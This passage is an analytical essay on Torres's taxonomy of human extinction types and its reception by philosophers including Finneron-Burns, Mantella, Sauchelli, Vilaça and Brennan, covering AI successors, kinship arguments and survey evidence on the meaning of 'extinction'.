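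In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres tries to connect the two groups through Elon Musk, who sides with the "humanists" against Page but owns Neuralink, a company that aims to connect human brains to AI. Torres concludes that Musk worries only about what might replace us. But a person with a brain implant is still a member of *Homo sapiens*, so the conclusion follows only if we also assume that such implants will lead to a world in which ordinary humans do not survive.

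Comparing two futures with equally many happy beings can separate indifference from pro-extinctionism. In the first, Homo sapiens lives alongside its successors; in the second, it has peacefully died out. Someone who thinks the futures equally good is indifferent to terminal extinction, and only someone who prefers the second is a pro-extinctionist. In the passages Torres quotes, neither Bostrom nor Ord shows a preference for the second future.

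Some moral theories could still support Shiller's conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill use estimates from the researcher Toby Newberry that Earth could support 10^10 lives per century without digital people and 10^14 with them. If total happiness were all that mattered and we could never leave Earth, this 10,000-fold difference would be a strong reason to replace us. But the same estimates give 10^34 digital lives per century for a civilisation spread across the Milky Way. Leaving Earth to Homo sapiens would then reduce the total by about one part in 10^20, so even someone who gave our species no special value would lose almost nothing by keeping it.

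Torres's charge does not fit Yudkowsky's sentence well, because in it he warns only about the deaths of people now alive. Altman gave a similar warning when he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Someone can sincerely fear this outcome and also hope for posthuman successors.

Torres grants that not everyone who signed the Statement on AI Risk shares the worldview Torres criticises, but adds that at least 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding comes from people who do. Even if that is right, the funding doesn't show what Hinton or any other signatory meant by "extinction". The charge may hold for some signatories, but nothing in the statement's text supports it.

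The narrow definition also appears in effective altruism, one of the movements Torres criticises. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on human extinction defines it as the destruction of all members of the species Homo sapiens. The entry also lists human extinction as one of Ord's three main types of existential catastrophe, which fits his broader use of "humanity" only if no worthy successors replace us. Effective altruists do not always seem to notice which definition they are using, which makes it less likely that they are deliberately trying to mislead the public.

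The charge is strongest against Greaves and MacAskill's terminology. Readers who see that they want to prevent "human extinction" would probably not guess that an AI could eliminate our species without causing human extinction in their sense. But the charge of indifference is overstated, since they describe that outcome as a danger and recommend spending money to prevent it.

Torres also needs more than their equivalence view to justify opposing replacement. In the Truthdig essay, they call themself a humanist and define humanists as people who oppose any posthumans replacing or marginalising our species within the next few centuries or millennia. An equivalence theorist can object to a violent or involuntary replacement, but has no reason to object to one that everyone freely chose and that harmed nobody. To oppose such a replacement, Torres would have to rely on the further-loss view they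 call humanism.

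## Objections and reception

Very little published work discusses the six types. Most responses to Torres concern the book as a whole or the campaign against TESCREAL, which someone can reject without faulting the taxonomy. Among philosophers, Finneron-Burns and Mantella engage most closely with the types. Finneron-Burns approaches the same ambiguity through the word "humanity", and Mantella adapts two of the types.

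### When humanity ends before Homo sapiens

In her 2024 paper in *The Monist*, Finneron-Burns quotes Torres's remark that "humanity" and "extinction" both have many legitimate definitions. She explains in a footnote that Torres's article is about senses of "extinction" and hers is about senses of "humanity". She begins with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings, which makes it easy to tell when humanity has ended. But she doubts that most people, when pressed, mean this. She cites a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of the ones before it. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

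Finneron-Burns adds three cases. In Last Man Standing, one man and one woman survive but cannot rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In Hell on Earth, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. Homo sapiens survives in all three cases, but she argues that humanity does not, because the people who remain can no longer reason, flourish or add to human culture.

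She admits that Last Man Standing raises the awkward question of how many people are enough to be humanity if two are too few. She takes the lack of a clear answer as further evidence that counting people is the wrong approach. But her own approach has a similar problem, because flourishing also comes in degrees. Medieval peasants in a plague year were surely part of humanity, so she would have to say how much worse than theirs our lives could get before humanity ended.

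None of the six types applies to any of these cases while someone is still alive. Last Man Standing would probably become a final extinction when the last survivor died, but the other two could continue for a million years without any type of extinction. If the damage were permanent, "existential catastrophe" would describe them better. Normative extinction is the closest of the six because it concerns the loss of something valuable. However, Torres applies it to successors, and the virus's victims are still Homo sapiens.

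Mantella removes that restriction. Mantella's example of normative extinction without the loss of the species is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which Homo sapiens survives but "humanity" does not. If reason, culture and flourishing are the attributes that matter, this wider version covers all three of Finneron-Burns's cases. However, a planet with 8 billion living people could then count as human extinction, which would confuse anyone who uses "extinction" as biologists do.

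Torres's distinction between temporary and permanent extinction would also be useful to Finneron-Burns. If a few people were immune to the virus and found a cure after fifty years, humanity would seem, on her definition, to have ended and then come back. She would need something like the difference between demographic and terminal extinction to say how this outcome was better than a virus with no cure.

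### Whether humanity needs human bodies

Finneron-Burns then considers the opposite possibility, that humanity could outlast Homo sapiens. She imagines that we upload our minds to machines, keeping our memories, values and consciousness, or that AI becomes conscious on its own. These beings could make scientific discoveries, feel emotions and live longer than we do, without physical pain. If humanity consisted only of abilities, achievements and flourishing, it would continue in these beings. Anyone who opposes extinction because it prevents happy lives would then have to explain what was wrong with the extinction of Homo sapiens.

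She avoids this conclusion by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On this definition, humanity ends if uploads or AI replace us, even if they can do everything we can. Terminal extinction is therefore enough to end humanity, but the Stupid Virus shows that it isn't necessary. She also holds that the survival of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction. If she is right, replacement by admirable successors would be no better than final extinction, though the difference matters greatly to Bostrom and Ord.

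To explain why bodies matter, Finneron-Burns uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots wrote the symphonies would not matter from the cosmic point of view, but it might matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, finds this unpersuasive because such kinship can guide rational choices, such as choices between policies, only if we have a sufficiently strong reason to care about it. Parents do favour their own children without first proving that they are better than other children, so kinship can sometimes be a reason. But Finneron-Burns needs kinship to support the much stronger claim that a world full of flourishing machines is no better than an empty one.

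Sauchelli begins instead by asking what kind of thing each of us is. According to animalism, we are human organisms, so an AI without a biological body could never be one of us. According to the psychological approach, we are minds, so an AI might be one of us if it had the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity, and if neither required a biological brain. Sauchelli is not convinced that our kind of consciousness is possible in digital form, and so doubts that current AI systems qualify.

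This suggests that the choice between the narrow and broad definitions of humanity may depend on metaphysics as well as on what people value. It also adds another possible disaster. If we are minds held together by memory, an event that broke everyone's chain of memories could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone's body survived in good health.

One of Sauchelli's cases exposes a gap in Torres's taxonomy. In it, a sudden deterioration of the environment forces people to gradually replace their bodies with artificial parts until only their brains or nervous systems are left. An animalist would have to call this our extinction, though Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not. We can't use Torres's types to settle the question without first deciding whether a human brain in an artificial body is still a member of Homo sapiens.

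### What most people mean by "human extinction"

Torres has changed both their terminology and their view of what "human extinction" ordinarily means. Before the book came out, they invited philosophers to take a survey in the Daily Nous post *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* and, in the comments, defined "terminal extinction" as the population falling permanently to zero and leaving no successors, which they now call final extinction. In a February 2023 *Aeon* essay, they treated final extinction as the prototypical conception. By June, in *Salon*, they took most people to mean terminal extinction in its present sense, with or without successors. The *AMA Journal of Ethics* paper also took the ordinary meaning to be the disappearance of our species.

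The two views are compatible if the first describes what people picture and the second describes how they apply the term. The prototypical bird flies, but people still call a penguin a bird. Someone might likewise picture an empty planet when they hear "human extinction" and still use the term for a planet where machines had replaced us.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence of what people mean by extinction. In one American survey, Coleman and colleagues told respondents that extinction meant "no human being will ever live anymore", which describes terminal extinction if respondents did not count posthumans as human beings. About 66% said it would be bad, compared with 69% in an earlier American survey that apparently did not include this explanation. The similar results suggest that people already had something close to this meaning in mind. But adding that nothing would replace humanity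 might have made little difference either, and Coleman and colleagues report no question about successors.

Coleman and colleagues also found that most respondents assumed a catastrophe that killed all living humans and caused great suffering, though they split about evenly on whether it would be sudden or gradual. People who picture extinction this way are thinking mainly of Going Extinct. Their picture fits both terminal and final extinction, and it is very different from one in which parents choose genetically altered children until no unaltered humans remain.

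Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name the three causes they thought most likely to lead to "the extinction of humanity" within a century. Respondents could interpret the phrase in their own way, but they named only causes, so someone who answered "AI" might have been picturing a planet run by machines or one with nothing left on it. In Truthdig, Torres cites a 2017 survey in which roughly 40% of the American public saw at least a 50% chance that global warming will cause human extinction. Those answers don't show whether people meant terminal or final extinction either, because global warming would not ordinarily leave a successor, and without one the two are the same event.

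The Legal Priorities Project, a research group concerned with law and future generations, lists a study by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter on the ordinary meaning of "existential risk". That term also covers disasters that people survive, so its ordinary meaning would not show what people mean by "human extinction".

A direct test would be to describe to people a world in which every human had died and conscious machines carried on, then ask them whether humans had gone extinct. People who said yes would be using the narrow definition. The test would also need a question about whether the outcome was bad, because people can accept that our species has gone extinct without regretting it. Mantella suspects that people in the West would care little about ceasing to be Homo sapiens if they could still feel, think, speak and judge. Finneron-Burns suspects that many would insist on human bodies.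 Both are guesses about what people value, so they don't settle what people mean by the word.

### Vilaça's reply to the Canadian paper

*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026) responded to Torres's paper on superintelligence in the same journal. Torres had written that bioethicists have not adequately examined the topic and that philosophers lack a robust framework for it. Vilaça searched Google Scholar for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework" and got 259 results, or 174 when he added "ethics". He argues that Torres should have shown why none of this work fills the gap.

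The number of results is weak evidence, because a paper can contain both phrases without discussing whether extinction would be bad, and Vilaça grants that some results may be irrelevant. But he is right that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims a gap exists. He also complains that Torres reduces transhumanists to two texts by Bostrom and often makes general claims with few or no references.

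Vilaça finds it unclear why the equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views should be the three main positions. Torres could reasonably answer that if Being Extinct can be compared with continuing to exist, it must be equally good, worse or better, and each view corresponds to one of these possibilities. The list would leave out only the view that the two cannot be compared.

In work with the philosopher Nicholas Agar, Vilaça also argues that superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat, so vivid that it distracts us from others that may deserve more of our limited capacity for worry. Vilaça thinks it may have distracted Torres. The warning about priorities is reasonable, but Torres doubts that the scenario will happen and examines it only to ask how bad it would be. The six types also apply equally well to other causes of extinction, such as a pandemic.

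Vilaça objects most strongly to the label "digital eugenics". In a footnote, Torres objected to the sort of digital eugenics that Lavazza and Vilaça's 2024 paper "explores". In Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres compares earlier eugenicists, who wanted certain human groups to dominate, with transhumanists who apparently want a new species to take over. Torres adds that digital eugenicists want to "do away with biology altogether". Vilaça replies that he and Lavazza never proposed this. They considered a successor only for cases where human extinction was already imminent and irreversible.

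The taxonomy supports Vilaça here. He and Lavazza start from a terminal extinction that nobody can prevent and ask how to keep it from also being final or normative. That is different from wanting a terminal extinction to happen, and Torres could have described the proposal more accurately in the taxonomy's terms.

Vilaça grants that human extinction is an important subject and that Torres's overview of the three positions may be a useful introduction to the debate. He also finds "interesting clues" in the paper about why the debate goes wrong, including the different conceptions of what it means to be human. Those conceptions are one of the two sources of ambiguity the taxonomy is meant to sort out, but Vilaça does not assess the six types.

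### Readers of the book

The astronomer Martin Rees endorsed Torres's Routledge book, calling it "fascinating" and praising its survey of the "surprisingly rich history of apocalyptic thought". He was praising the history, which takes up the first half of the book, not the definitions in Chapter 7. Timothy Sweet reviewed the book in *History: Reviews of New Books* in May 2024.

Mantella makes more use of the philosophical half, taking from the book most of the arguments about why extinction would be bad. Mantella calls the book detailed and well written but finds the classification "very complex", and keeps only the two types needed for the article's main aim of making extinction seem less like an absolute evil that can override every other political concern.

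Mantella misstates one of Torres's views, writing that on an equivalence view the tragedy would be the same whether 90% or 100% of humanity died. With 8 billion people alive, a disaster that killed everyone would kill 800 million more people than one that killed 90%, and an equivalence theorist can count all of those deaths as making it worse.

Some of Mantella's criticisms are similar to Vilaça's. Torres claims that most philosophers who have written about human extinction are pro-extinctionists, but Mantella notes that Torres gives no figures. Mantella also mentions the Argentine philosopher Julio Cabrera, whose work Torres seems not to know. Cabrera thinks having children is wrong but regards the resulting extinction as neither good nor bad.

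Mantella's doubts about "unfinished business" bear more directly on the types, because premature extinction requires a goal that humanity has not yet reached. Mantella argues that speaking of humanity's goal assumes that past generations were engaged in the same project as we are and that future ones would care enough to continue it. Mantella thinks this shared project is an illusion, though one that gives many people's lives meaning. The idea of premature extinction can still apply if the goal belongs to particular people. Extinction next year would come too soon for a physicist who wanted a complete theory of the universe, even if past generations had no interest in one.

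### The quarrel over TESCREAL

Ozy Brennan's *Asterisk* magazine essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* criticises the campaign but does not discuss the six types. Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from us can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats both believing in elections.

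Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Such a person may simply want Homo sapiens to go on living, which would make them an exception to Torres's charge that people who warn about extinction don't care whether our species survives. Membership of a movement on the list is therefore poor evidence of which type of extinction someone fears.

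Brennan also argues that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts, such as whether AI is likely to kill us, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is true when the probabilities are high. A 10% chance of AI killing all 8 billion of us means 800 million expected deaths and, under an equivalence view, that is reason enough to act. If the chance were one in a billion, there would be 8 expected deaths, and only a very large loss beyond those deaths could make the risk a priority. Brennan replies that hardly anyone reorganises their life around chances that small.

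Even Brennan confuses extinction with existential catastrophe, as Torres does. Ord estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe, and Brennan reports this as the chance that it causes human extinction.

Finally, Brennan objects to Torres's alternative, which is to slow or halt technological innovation. Torres argues that technology is far more likely to cause our extinction than to save us from the Sun in a billion years or so. Brennan answers that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% today, and that giving up economic growth and the control of nature would lead to many deaths. This objection is especially serious for equivalence theorists, who think preventing extinction matters only for the sake of the people who would suffer or die in it. On their view, the people who would die without modern medicine matter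 just as much.
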